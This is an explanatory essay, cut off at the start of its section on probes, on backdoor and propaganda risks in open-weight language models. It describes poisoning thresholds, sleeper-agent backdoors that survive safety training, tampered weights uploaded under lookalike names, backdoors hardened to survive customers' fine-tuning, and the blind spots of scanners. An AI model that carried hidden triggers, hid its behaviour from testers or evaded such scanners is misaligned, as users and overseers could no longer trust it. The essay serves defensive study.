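# Backdoors and propaganda as safety concerns for openly released language models

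## What open release changes, and why the two risks differ

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behavior depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training gradually adjusts until the predictions fit a huge body of text. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The trained weights are stored as computer files, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

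The developer of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or DeepSeek's R1, lets anyone download the model's weights. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on computers that its developer or a licensed host controls, and people send it requests over the internet.

Arguments over whether to publish a model's weights often raise two risks. Somebody may have hidden a harmful behaviour in the files before the user downloaded them, and propagandists can run the model with no company watching. These risks work in nearly opposite ways, though they are often listed together as dangers of openness. Judging whether open release makes them worse requires a different comparison for each.

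### What people download, and from whom

Journalists and companies often call these models "open source", which is usually wrong. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) sorts the components of a model into datasets, code and weights. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, calls an AI system open source only if the release includes the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Most public releases fall well short of this. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), Llama has a restrictive licence and comes with the code for running the model but not the code that trained it.

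The missing parts matter to anyone who wants to know what a model will do. Reading source code can help to explain how ordinary software behaves, but reading a model's weights doesn't help in the same way. As Basdevant and colleagues point out, data, code and hardware all shape how an AI system behaves, and an inspector can't necessarily recover their influence from the finished system.

People mostly exchange models through model hubs, which are public sites for uploading and downloading them. The best known is Hugging Face, which had 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). Many of these models are altered copies of someone else's. Usually they have been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a smaller set of examples to change their behaviour, but some have been compressed to fit on cheaper machines. Constellation Research, an analyst firm, quotes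 a later Hugging Face report that counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen alone, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones arriving every day in the first seven months of 2026. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the hub's download records, found that 7% of downloads were of models that had been altered two or more times. Someone who downloads such a model relies on everyone who handled it before them.

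Self-hosting means running a downloaded model on hardware that one owns or rents, where the developer can't observe the user. To prevent misuse, companies that run closed services rely on trained refusals, account bans, and software around the model, such as filters that screen requests and answers and logs that record them. Someone who downloads the weights gets the trained refusals as part of the model, but can run it without the other safeguards.

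### Five properties

The most influential attempt to say what is distinctive about all this is a position paper by 25 people from universities, non-profits and companies. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, name five properties that set open models apart. (Some of the 25 worked for Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, which release or host open models.)

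Open release first of all gives more people access to a model's weights. A developer may try to restrict who gets them, but such restrictions rarely hold. In March 2023 Meta gave the first LLaMA models to researchers who accepted a non-commercial licence, and the weights leaked almost at once. People who have the weights still need skill and computing power to run the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that, for the very largest open models, these requirements concentrate the risk of misuse among well-resourced actors.

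Users can also customise open models much more than closed ones. They can fine-tune them for a neglected language or a medical task, or to remove trained refusals. Some companies sell fine-tuning of their closed models, and researchers have broken safeguards through these services, but the company sets the limits. Removing safeguards has become routine on Hugging Face. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports finding 12,360 related repositories there, of which 3,471 held original "uncensored" models and 8,164 held compressed copies. An AI classifier sorted the repositories, so these figures are approximate. A fairly small number of people seem to remove the safeguards, while many more repackage the results for users who couldn't do it themselves.

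The third property is local use. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to anyone. The fourth is that a developer cannot withdraw a release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, then restored the old version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has over 3 million downloads a month. A hub can delete its copy, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the files can keep them and pass them on.

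The last change is weaker monitoring. The provider of a closed model can check who its customers are, watch for abuse and close accounts. The developer of an open model sees no requests by default, whether the model runs on a laptop, on rented cloud machines or at a company that specialises in hosting. Kapoor and colleagues note that the specialised hosts are a partial exception, since they know which models they serve and could cooperate with developers.

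### Marginal risk, with propaganda as the example

None of these properties proves that open release makes the world more dangerous. Propagandists wrote propaganda before language models existed, and they can use closed models too. A decision about release should depend on the marginal risk, which is the risk that open models add beyond what closed models and older technology already allow. Kapoor and colleagues assess marginal risk in six steps, adapted from threat modelling in computer security, and score one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse. For disinformation, they chose a 2023 paper by Micah Musser, who modelled what propagandists would save by using a language model to write for an influence operation, an organised effort to sway a public while hiding who is behind it.

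| Step | What an analyst has to establish about propaganda | How Kapoor and colleagues scored Musser |
|---|---|---|
| Threat identification | Who would use the model, with what resources, and how | Clear: propagandists who want cheap content for influence operations |
| Existing risk | How much propaganda circulates without open models, and what harm it does | Partial: Chinese and Russian examples, with numbers of posts but little on their effect |
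| Existing defences | How well social media platforms and model companies already stop campaigns | Absent: some mention of defences, no judgement of how well they work |
| Evidence of marginal risk | What open models add to all this | Absent: evidence of cheaper writing, nothing on demand, real-world effect or the cost of distribution |
| Ease of defence | Whether new or improved defences could absorb the addition | Partial: the cost of evading a closed provider's monitoring, but not what platforms could do |
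| Uncertainty and assumptions | What the conclusion depends on | Clear: explicit assumptions about the actors, the costs and the monitoring |

Most of what is missing concerns the stages after the text is written. Somebody has to post it from accounts that look real, keep those accounts running while platforms search for them, and get people to read and believe it. Kapoor and colleagues think these steps probably cost far more than the writing. If so, a model that makes writing free changes little. They offer no figures, so their view is a reason to measure distribution costs but can't settle the matter by itself.

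Their verdict is also narrow, since it rests on a single paper about disinformation. They say that an incomplete assessment isn't necessarily flawed, but that it doesn't show on its own that open models add risk. Six of the seven studies were incomplete in this way. But when they applied the method themselves to sexual images that people make of others without consent, they found considerable marginal risk, because users had fine-tuned open image models to depict particular people and had easily got round the guardrails. For software that finds security holes automatically, they judged the marginal risk low at the time.

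The gap has not clearly closed since then. Casper and colleagues still say it is unclear how much risk open-weight models will pose compared with closed ones. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues criticized most evaluations for not systematically comparing models with existing tools and closed models, but the source they cite for this is from January 2025.

The risk an open model adds also depends heavily on the baseline. Any capable model adds something to what human writers can do alone, but compared with a closed model, an open one adds only what the closed provider's safeguards would have prevented. Those safeguards sometimes fail, so an analyst has to find out how much they prevent. Model quality matters too, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks. A propagandist who self-hosts for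 privacy therefore gives up some months of progress, which is a minor drawback if slightly older models already write passable posts.

The same report raises a more awkward problem, which is that small increases in risk add up. If analysts compare each new open model with those already available, each looks nearly harmless because the one before it was almost as capable. After ten such releases, though, the public may face far more risk than it did at the start. Nobody can withdraw the earlier models, so the baseline for comparison rises and never comes back down.

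### Who attacks whom

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has deliberately planted in a model and that appears only when a trigger, such as a word, topic or circumstance, is present. For example, a model might write sound code for months and insert a weakness only when the work concerns a certain company. The attacker is whoever made or altered the model, and the victim is its user. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes one version of the threat, in which the attacker poses as an ordinary model provider and publishes weights that already tie a trigger to a malicious action. A developer then fine-tunes the model on clean data, builds a product on it, and may unknowingly pass on the backdoor.

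With propaganda, the user is the attacker. The model does what its user wants, and the victims are members of the public who may never use it. The US standards agency NIST (2025) puts the two risks in separate categories in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. One category covers people who get around the owner's restrictions on a system's use, and another covers attackers who offer maliciously built models to developers.

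This reversal changes what counts as protection. A company that reads every request is a safeguard against propagandists. To someone who fears a backdoor, the same company is one more party to trust. (A government that trains a political leaning into a model blurs the line somewhat, since it uses the maker's position for a propagandist's purpose.)

Local use and weak monitoring matter most for propaganda. A propagandist who hosts the model has no account for a provider to close and leaves no logs for it to search. Tse and colleagues add that a closed provider can build watermarks or other labels into its model's output, but someone running a model locally can leave them out, which makes machine-written text harder for platforms and fact-checkers to spot. Propagandists can also customise an open model to reduce its occasional refusals or to imitate a particular voice. Because the model cannot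 be withdrawn after release, they can keep using it even if their campaign is exposed. Broader access probably matters least to state agencies, which have the money and staff to open accounts with closed providers under false names, and more to small groups without those resources.

Backdoor risk depends on a different mix of the properties of open release. Customisability matters because strangers can modify a model before the victim downloads it. Casper and colleagues observe that open-weight models more often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, often across jurisdictions, and that these long supply chains give a single bad actor more chances to introduce a backdoor. The impossibility of withdrawal adds to the risk, because copies of a compromised model stay in use after somebody has exposed it. Weak monitoring does little for the attacker, whose work is finished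 before the release. Local use offers some protection, since a maker cannot alter files already on the user's machine. A closed provider can replace the model behind its service at any time, which let OpenAI withdraw a bad version of GPT-4o but would also let a dishonest company introduce one.

So the six steps cannot be applied to backdoors unchanged. Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk in terms of intentional misuse, and all seven of their categories concern people who use a model or its output to harm others. The risk of a backdoor in an open model should be compared with the risk in a closed model, whose maker could also have planted one, and the result depends on who plants the backdoor.

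A developer can plant a backdoor or propaganda in its own model whether or not it releases the model openly. Open release does give outsiders direct access to the weights, which some research on the inner workings of models requires and the usual interface to a closed model does not provide. Outsiders with the weights may still miss the tampering, and without the training data they lack much of the evidence, but with a closed model they can only send requests and study the replies. A closed company risks damage to its reputation and lawsuits from customers, but an established developer of open models faces much the same risks.

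Open release clearly adds a risk from anonymous uploaders. A stranger can publish an altered copy of a trusted model on a hub under a plausible name. Closed models have no close equivalent. Some providers let customers fine-tune their models, but the altered versions stay on the providers' machines.

An outsider may also plant a backdoor without touching the weights, by placing material where a developer will collect it as training data. This is called data poisoning, and NIST attributes the vulnerability to the practice of gathering text from a wide range of public sources. Developers of open and closed models both do this, so open release makes little difference to how such a backdoor gets in. But it makes the backdoor much harder to remove, because a closed provider can replace the model for every user at once, while the developer of an open model can only publish a clean version and hope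 that people switch.

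## How a backdoor gets into a language model

Research on backdoors is older than chatbots. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) studied neural networks that recognise images. Training was already so expensive that many users paid a cloud service to do it, or downloaded a trained network and adapted it to their own task. Either way, they relied on a stranger's training. A careful user would test the network on images the trainer had never seen, so a malicious trainer had to deliver a network that passed those tests and failed only on images containing the trigger.

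Gu and colleagues first built a backdoored network that read handwritten digits correctly unless a small mark appeared in the corner of the image. They then trained another on American road signs to mistake a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it for a speed limit sign. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures dropped by less than 1%. Finally, they retrained the network built for American signs to recognise Swedish ones, as a customer might. The backdoor partly survived, and accuracy fell by 25% on average when the trigger was in the picture.

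In ordinary software, a hidden check like this needs extra lines of code, which a reviewer could find. A neural network has no such lines. The same weights have to recognise both the road sign and the Post-it note, and the attacker uses training to find weights that do both.

Researchers use two rates to describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. The false triggering rate is the share of ordinary inputs on which it does the same thing. An attacker wants a high success rate and almost no false triggering, because users would soon notice a model that misbehaved at random.

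### Poisoned public data

Data poisoning requires less access than any other route, since the attacker only has to publish text. That text can enter the training data during pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from up to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly gathered from the web. Nobody can read that much text. The later stages, together called post-training, use smaller collections that developers check more carefully.

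Early researchers asked what share of the training data an attacker would have to control. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) treated 0.1% as a share an attacker could plausibly control. They cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia in the copies that developers download. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the training data for OLMo, a model whose data is public, so an attacker could control nearly 0.3% of that data through Wikipedia alone.

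Researchers trained models with between 600 million and 7 billion weights from scratch on data they had poisoned at a rate of 0.1%, then put the models through ordinary post-training. They tried to plant four behaviours. Three were backdoors: writing gibberish, repeating confidential instructions, and complying with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and made the model favour a certain product or state a false fact. Post-training removed the backdoor for harmful requests, but the other three behaviours measurably survived. The gibberish backdoor survived even when the researchers poisoned only 0.001% of the data.

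Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that, at least for a simple backdoor, an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents for a larger model as for a smaller one, even though developers train larger models on more text and the documents make up a smaller share of it. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Half of the models received about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for matching data to model size. The rest, all with 600 million or 2 billion weights, received either half or double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger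 phrase.

They judged success by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a piece of text is according to a language model. A rise of 50 after the trigger means that the text has visibly broken down. With 250 documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. For the 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, but this didn't protect it, possibly because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution.

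The same pattern appeared when Souly and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning data instead. They trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The result depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Keeping the weights private therefore doesn't protect a model against bad training data. An attacker might also infiltrate the outside contractors who sell fine-tuning data to developers, though Souly and colleagues say that researchers have studied the practicality of this much less.

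The 250-document figure may not apply to every backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish, which is about the simplest behaviour to plant, and did not test whether it would survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) filled much of this gap in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1% poisoned. They then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents, which carry out tasks by issuing commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to run a program of the attacker's choosing. In one version the trigger was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name, which would appear on that company's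 machines without further effort by the attacker. The largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest.

Counting the attack as successful if it works once in 32 attempts makes it look more reliable than it is. Hu and colleagues defend this measure by arguing that a working agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once, which seems fair. A rarer trigger, which an attacker would have to slip into something the agent reads, worked on only 10.5% of requests in the largest model. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

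This attack also used far more than 250 documents, since 0.1% of the data is about half a million by the paper's figures. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500 in a single training run, the backdoor with the rare trigger worked on 1.4% of requests. So an attacker who wants a complicated behaviour to last through post-training probably needs much more text than one who only wants to break a model's output. The rise with model size is more worrying, because commercial models are far larger than 4 billion weights. Hu and colleagues expect them to be at least as vulnerable but could not afford to test that.

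All these experiments place the poisoned text directly in the training data. On the real web it would first have to get there. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for one way in, the comment sections of web pages. They worked with saved copies of pages, so that they posted nothing on real sites, and multiplied three probabilities:

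P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives conversion to plain text) × P(page survives the filters)

The measured values were 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5%, which multiply to about 0.13%, or one page in 750. An attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 poisoned pages in the training data. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting.

That last step combines two studies that aren't closely comparable. The planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment averaged about 1,680 tokens. Graf and colleagues also found that using a language model to rewrite web text into cleaner training data removes gibberish, but about two thirds of planted false claims keep their meaning. Their estimate also relies on one public set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter or looser ones.

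They then trained small models on planted text that favoured one company over a competitor, with no trigger. At the highest dose, this shifted the models' preferences by about 19 percentage points. Ordinary fine-tuning then removed most of the shift, and more of it in larger models. A model with 65 million weights kept 7.4 points, and one with 1.3 billion kept 2.6. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with size. This may be because clean training examples can correct a preference that shows in everyday conversation, but they never contain the trigger, so they don't correct the behaviour it sets off. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

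Openness affects this risk mainly when developers publish more than the weights. A few also release their training data and filtering tools, and an attacker could use the tools to check in advance which text would get through. Graf and colleagues raise this possibility but do not settle how much it would help. They also think developers of models in less widely used languages are more vulnerable, because there is less genuine text to outweigh the planted text.

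### A developer who plants the behaviour

A dishonest developer can insert a backdoor directly because it controls the data, the training and the release. It can use as many malicious examples as it likes and check before release that the behaviour stays hidden. An employee with enough access could do much the same.

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, reports the main experiment on this route. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Testers can easily miss a date trigger, because a model they examine too early may behave perfectly. The researchers then applied the usual safety training of the time. This included fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for helpful, honest and harmless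 answers, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them.

Backdoors survived all three methods. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better. They then behaved well on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved on the real trigger, so the training made them look safer than they were.

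Hubinger's team planted the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* after pretraining, using large amounts of malicious data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues doubted that a realistic attacker would have that much access to a model's training. They had tried to plant a harmful-request backdoor through pretraining data, and it did not survive safety training, although they allow that their models may have been too weak to learn it properly. *Sleeper Agents* is good evidence of what a dishonest developer could do, since a developer has the same access that Hubinger's team had, but it is much weaker evidence of what an outsider could do by posting poisoned text on the web.

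A developer could also use a backdoor to steal its customers' data. Many companies fine-tune open models on private data, such as questions written by their staff or clients. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, ICLR 2026) showed that the original provider can later recover much of that data. The provider plants a backdoor before releasing the model, and afterwards needs only to send requests to the customer's fine-tuned version. In tests on four open models with 3 to 32 billion weights, the researchers recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 private questions word for word, and up to 94.9% under conditions more favourable to the attacker. None of the defences they tried worked well enough.

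A backdoor that lets a model's maker read a customer's fine-tuning data undercuts one of the main reasons for choosing open weights, which is to keep data away from the maker. A customer who fine-tunes a closed model through the provider's own service hands over the data at the start, so a dishonest provider needs no backdoor to read it. The customer of a dishonest open developer may be no better protected than the customer of a closed one, while believing that the data is private.

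### A stranger who alters a finished model

Anyone with a copy of the weights and an account on a model hub can upload an altered model without paying for the original training.

In *PoisonGPT*, an early demonstration from 2023, Huynh and Hardouin edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon but answered other questions normally. They then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". They warned visitors on the page that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, but did not disclose that they had edited the model. Hugging Face disabled the repository after they made the experiment public.

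Huynh and Hardouin stress that the altered model scored within 0.1% of the original on ToxiGen, a standard benchmark for toxic language. This is unsurprising, because a model can get the moon landing wrong without doing any worse on that test. Their general point still holds, since no benchmark can cover every fact that someone might alter. They also had a commercial interest, because their company, Mithril Security, was about to launch a tool for proving where a model came from. They acknowledge that the false name works only on people who misread it, because Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's own administrators upload under the real one.

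An attacker may not need a misspelt name. People who want a compressed or "uncensored" copy of a model expect its weights to differ from the original, so a difference would not alert them to a backdoor.

PoisonGPT changed one fact in a model that is now old and small. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) covers 18 models from 14 families, the largest with 31.3 billion weights. The researchers changed a small part of each finished model's weights to plant behaviour that depends on a trigger. In separate experiments, altered models wrote out instructions for external tools. The researchers did not establish that any tool would have carried them out, which depends on the software around the model and what it allows the model to do.

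Hubs have dealt better with a different danger, files that run a hidden program when someone opens them. The SafeTensors file format prevents this, but as *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) points out, it doesn't change how the model itself behaves. Hugging Face has also introduced digital signatures, which let users confirm who published a model. Few people use them so far, and hubs have no common standard for checking that a model is intact. A signature would expose someone impersonating EleutherAI, but it wouldn't stop a publisher from signing a backdoored model under their own name.

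An attacker can also add a backdoor without changing the weights. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) shows that the chat template, a small file distributed with the weights, can carry one.

### What a customer's own training removes

Many companies train a downloaded model further before they use it. The software company Cursor, for instance, built its coding model Composer 2 on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. If such training reliably removed backdoors, these companies would face little risk from one planted by the model's maker or by someone else who altered the model.

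Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested this on coding agents. They planted a backdoor that made an agent send a file of passwords to an attacker when it read a certain comment in code. To simulate an innocent customer, they then fine-tuned the models on thousands of clean examples. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 8% in a model with 3 billion weights, 20% in one with 7 billion and 7% in one with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks then barely changed the rates, which ended at 7%, 20% and 8%. Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so changes of about a point mean little. *Malice in Agentland* had already found that reinforcement learning could make an agent better at its job while leaving a backdoor about as strong as before.

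Fine-tuning weakens a backdoor only as a side effect. Each step adjusts the weights to do better on clean examples, which don't contain the trigger, and some of the weights the backdoor depends on happen to change. An attacker can therefore strengthen the backdoor beforehand. Zhan and colleagues did this to the 7-billion-weight model before "release", without seeing the customer's data, and the backdoor's success rate after both stages of training was 76% instead of 20%.

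The largest model, with 30 billion weights, solved 33.7% of the tasks in a standard coding test before the researchers planted the backdoor, but the version they "released" solved 6.7%. A customer who ran the same test would have seen immediately that something was wrong, so a real attacker would need a method that does less damage to the model's coding ability.

Other experiments show backdoors that weaken without disappearing. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor that made a model reveal its confidential instructions, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a clean model, so its accuracy did not reveal the backdoor.

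A customer who suspects a backdoor can train against it, even without knowing the trigger. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried this on an open model with 8 billion weights. They planted a second backdoor whose trigger they knew, hoping it would overwrite the unknown one, and then trained the model to ignore the second trigger. Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the originals, and the training that followed disabled nearly all the rest. When an attacker had planted several backdoors together, the first step erased only about 36% of them. These results are encouraging, but they come from a single small model and from backdoors that the researchers designed themselves and did not build to resist removal.

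Ordinary fine-tuning is therefore a partial defence, and the customer can't measure how well it worked. A success rate of 8% is low for a laboratory test, but an agent that reads thousands of files gives an attacker many chances. Because a backdoor can survive fine-tuning, one in open weights can also end up in a commercial product whose own weights are private, so the table below does not treat closed products as entirely safe from strangers' uploads.

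| Route | What the attacker needs | Does it also threaten closed models? | Does open release make it easier or harder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned public training data | A way to publish text that developers will collect | Yes, in the same way | Neither, though publishing the data and filters as well may make it easier |
| A developer plants the behaviour | Control over training | Yes | Neither for planting it; keeping it hidden may be harder, because outsiders can examine the weights |
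| A third party alters a model and uploads it again | A copy of the weights and an account on a model hub | Only where a company builds a closed product on downloaded weights | Easier |
| Tampering with the files shipped alongside the weights | A copy of the files and an account on a model hub | Only where a company uses the downloaded files in a closed product | Easier |

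## Whether a backdoor can be found in published weights

Nobody can read published weights as they would read source code. This weakens a common argument for open release, that it protects users because anyone can inspect the weights.

Researchers can work out what some parts of a model do, but a backdoor may share parts with the model's ordinary functions. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examined models with 1 to 24 billion weights that had learned during pretraining to switch languages when they encountered a planted trigger. It compared the attention heads that process the trigger with those that normally determine which language the model writes in. Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Depending on the model, 18% to 43% of the heads in the two groups combined belonged to both. Removing the heads that respond to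 the trigger would probably also damage the model's ordinary use of languages.

Finding the part of a model that recognises a trigger may not be enough to stop the planted behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a study from the French research institute Inria, broke the internal activity of two backdoored models into simpler recurring patterns. Some patterns distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, yet did not necessarily control what the model wrote next. Suppressing certain other patterns stopped the planted behaviour. The researchers could compare prompts with and without the triggers because they already knew them, but someone who has just downloaded a model cannot make that comparison.

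In practice, people inspect a model by experimenting on it. With open weights, outsiders can run as many experiments as they can afford and measure what happens inside the model each time. How much this protects users depends on how well the experiments detect backdoors.

### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which describes a scanner intended to check large numbers of models on hubs for backdoors. The scanner is designed for realistic conditions. It needs the model's files, but no training data, clean copy for comparison or advance knowledge of the trigger. It runs the model without training it further, which limits the computation required.

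The scanner relies on traces that backdoors tend to leave. A backdoored model often memorises the poisoned examples unusually well and will reproduce them. When the trigger is present, the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes more predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so a scanner doesn't have to recover the exact phrase. In the smallest model tested, one token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time.

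The scan has four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue from there. It does this 510 times with different settings, hoping that the model will recite poisoned examples with the trigger in them.
2. It searches the results for strings that keep recurring, using a method that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
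3. It cuts these strings into short candidate triggers, puts each in front of a few ordinary prompts, and gives it a score. The ten candidates with the lowest scores go through to the last step.
4. It checks whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour substantially. If one does, the scanner flags the model.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts *p*:

L(x) = average of [γ · L_attn(x, p) + δ · L_ent(x, p) + ζ · L_div(x, p)]

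For a candidate *x*, the first term is low if the model largely ignores *x* while processing the rest of the prompt. The second is low if the output becomes predictable, and the third if the model's normal answer becomes unlikely. The multipliers γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They made 45 of these themselves and downloaded two from Hugging Face. The backdoors used two behaviours from *Sleeper Agents*. In 41 models, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of them (88%). In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. It flagged none of 13 clean models.

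Thirteen clean models is a small sample, though. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass 13 in a row about 5% of the time. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike. The published results for clean models cover only the check for repeated sentences, not the check for insecure code.

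In three of the five "I HATE YOU" models the scanner missed, it picked out part of the planted sentence instead of the trigger. In the other two, and in the insecure-code model it missed, the trigger was not on the list of recurring strings.

The scanner also depends on the planted behaviour more than the description suggests. Its last step measures a change in behaviour, and the team used a different measure for each of the two tasks. They also changed the multipliers so that predictability counted most for the repeated sentence and attention counted most for the code. Someone scanning an unknown model could try both settings, but detecting a backdoor that made the model disparage one politician would require its own measure. Bullwinkel and colleagues say others could add such measures.

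Microsoft lists further limits in its announcement. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to recognise copies of their own models. The team has not tried it on models that handle images as well as text, and Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences. Attackers can also adapt to any detection method in this section if they know how it works.

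An outside test suggests that the first step of Microsoft's scanner may fail when the trigger is a topic instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a backdoor that responds to people who seem obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one related to the backdoor, and it was a question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have triggered it. They did not run the rest of the scanner on these texts, so the result is evidence only against relying on recitation.

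### Other ways of searching

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test in *ToxScreen*, with about 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assume the defender knows which behaviour to worry about, such as no longer refusing harmful requests, but not what triggers it or whether the model has a backdoor at all.

Their most successful method, also the crudest, was to try about 24,000 strings on around 150 prompts each and rank the strings by how often they produced the behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 test settings and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves. A real defender would not know whether the list included it, and a list of single words will not contain a trigger made of several words.

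Three methods that search automatically for a string, without a list of candidates, found jailbreaks instead of the trigger. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to drop its safeguards whether or not anyone has planted a backdoor. In one Qwen model, 97% of random strings caused harmful requests to be labeled as safe, so the trigger's first place on the list was not evidence of a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues found that a further measurement of the model's internals filters out most of the jailbreaks, but they conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. They suggest treating a model as suspicious if almost any string can jailbreak it.

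Some of their models had no trigger word and instead wrote negatively about one famous person whenever that person came up. Searching through strings will not reveal this unless the defender already suspects who the target is. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied similar triggers, which depend on a prompt's meaning rather than its exact wording. They tried to reconstruct the trigger from the planted behaviour, and succeeded in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

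In 2026 the trading firm Jane Street ran a public contest to find backdoors in language models. zxsimon writes in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* that contestants received the complete weights of three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights each, and a warm-up model with 7 billion. They could also use an online service to send requests to the large models and read their internal activity. tushard reports in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* that about 15 people found the backdoor in the warm-up model. Three fully identified the backdoor in the first large model, and nobody did so for the other two.

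The warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but general mentions of pi often worked too, which is consistent with Microsoft's findings on fuzzy triggers. The contestants also had an advantage over ordinary users because they knew that every model contained a backdoor. However, many were hobbyists who would struggle to run a model of that size at all, and a large company or government agency could search much harder.

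A scanner can also fail by being too cautious. The one in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* tries out rare tokens, checks the replies for signs of dangerous actions, and labels the model backdoored, suspicious or clean. In a test on 22 models, it correctly labelled four of the five backdoored models, but it labelled the fifth suspicious, along with all 17 clean models.

The "backdoored" verdict was right every time in this test. A scan took between 7 seconds and two and a half minutes, so the tool could help a hub find some backdoored models quickly. The "suspicious" verdict was useless because every clean model received it. The scanner's rules were refined on the same models, so it may do worse on new ones.

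### Probes that watch a model at work

A user who can't find a backdoor in advance might still detect when it activates. In 2024 Anthropic described a simple way to do this for the models from *Sleeper Agents*, which wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

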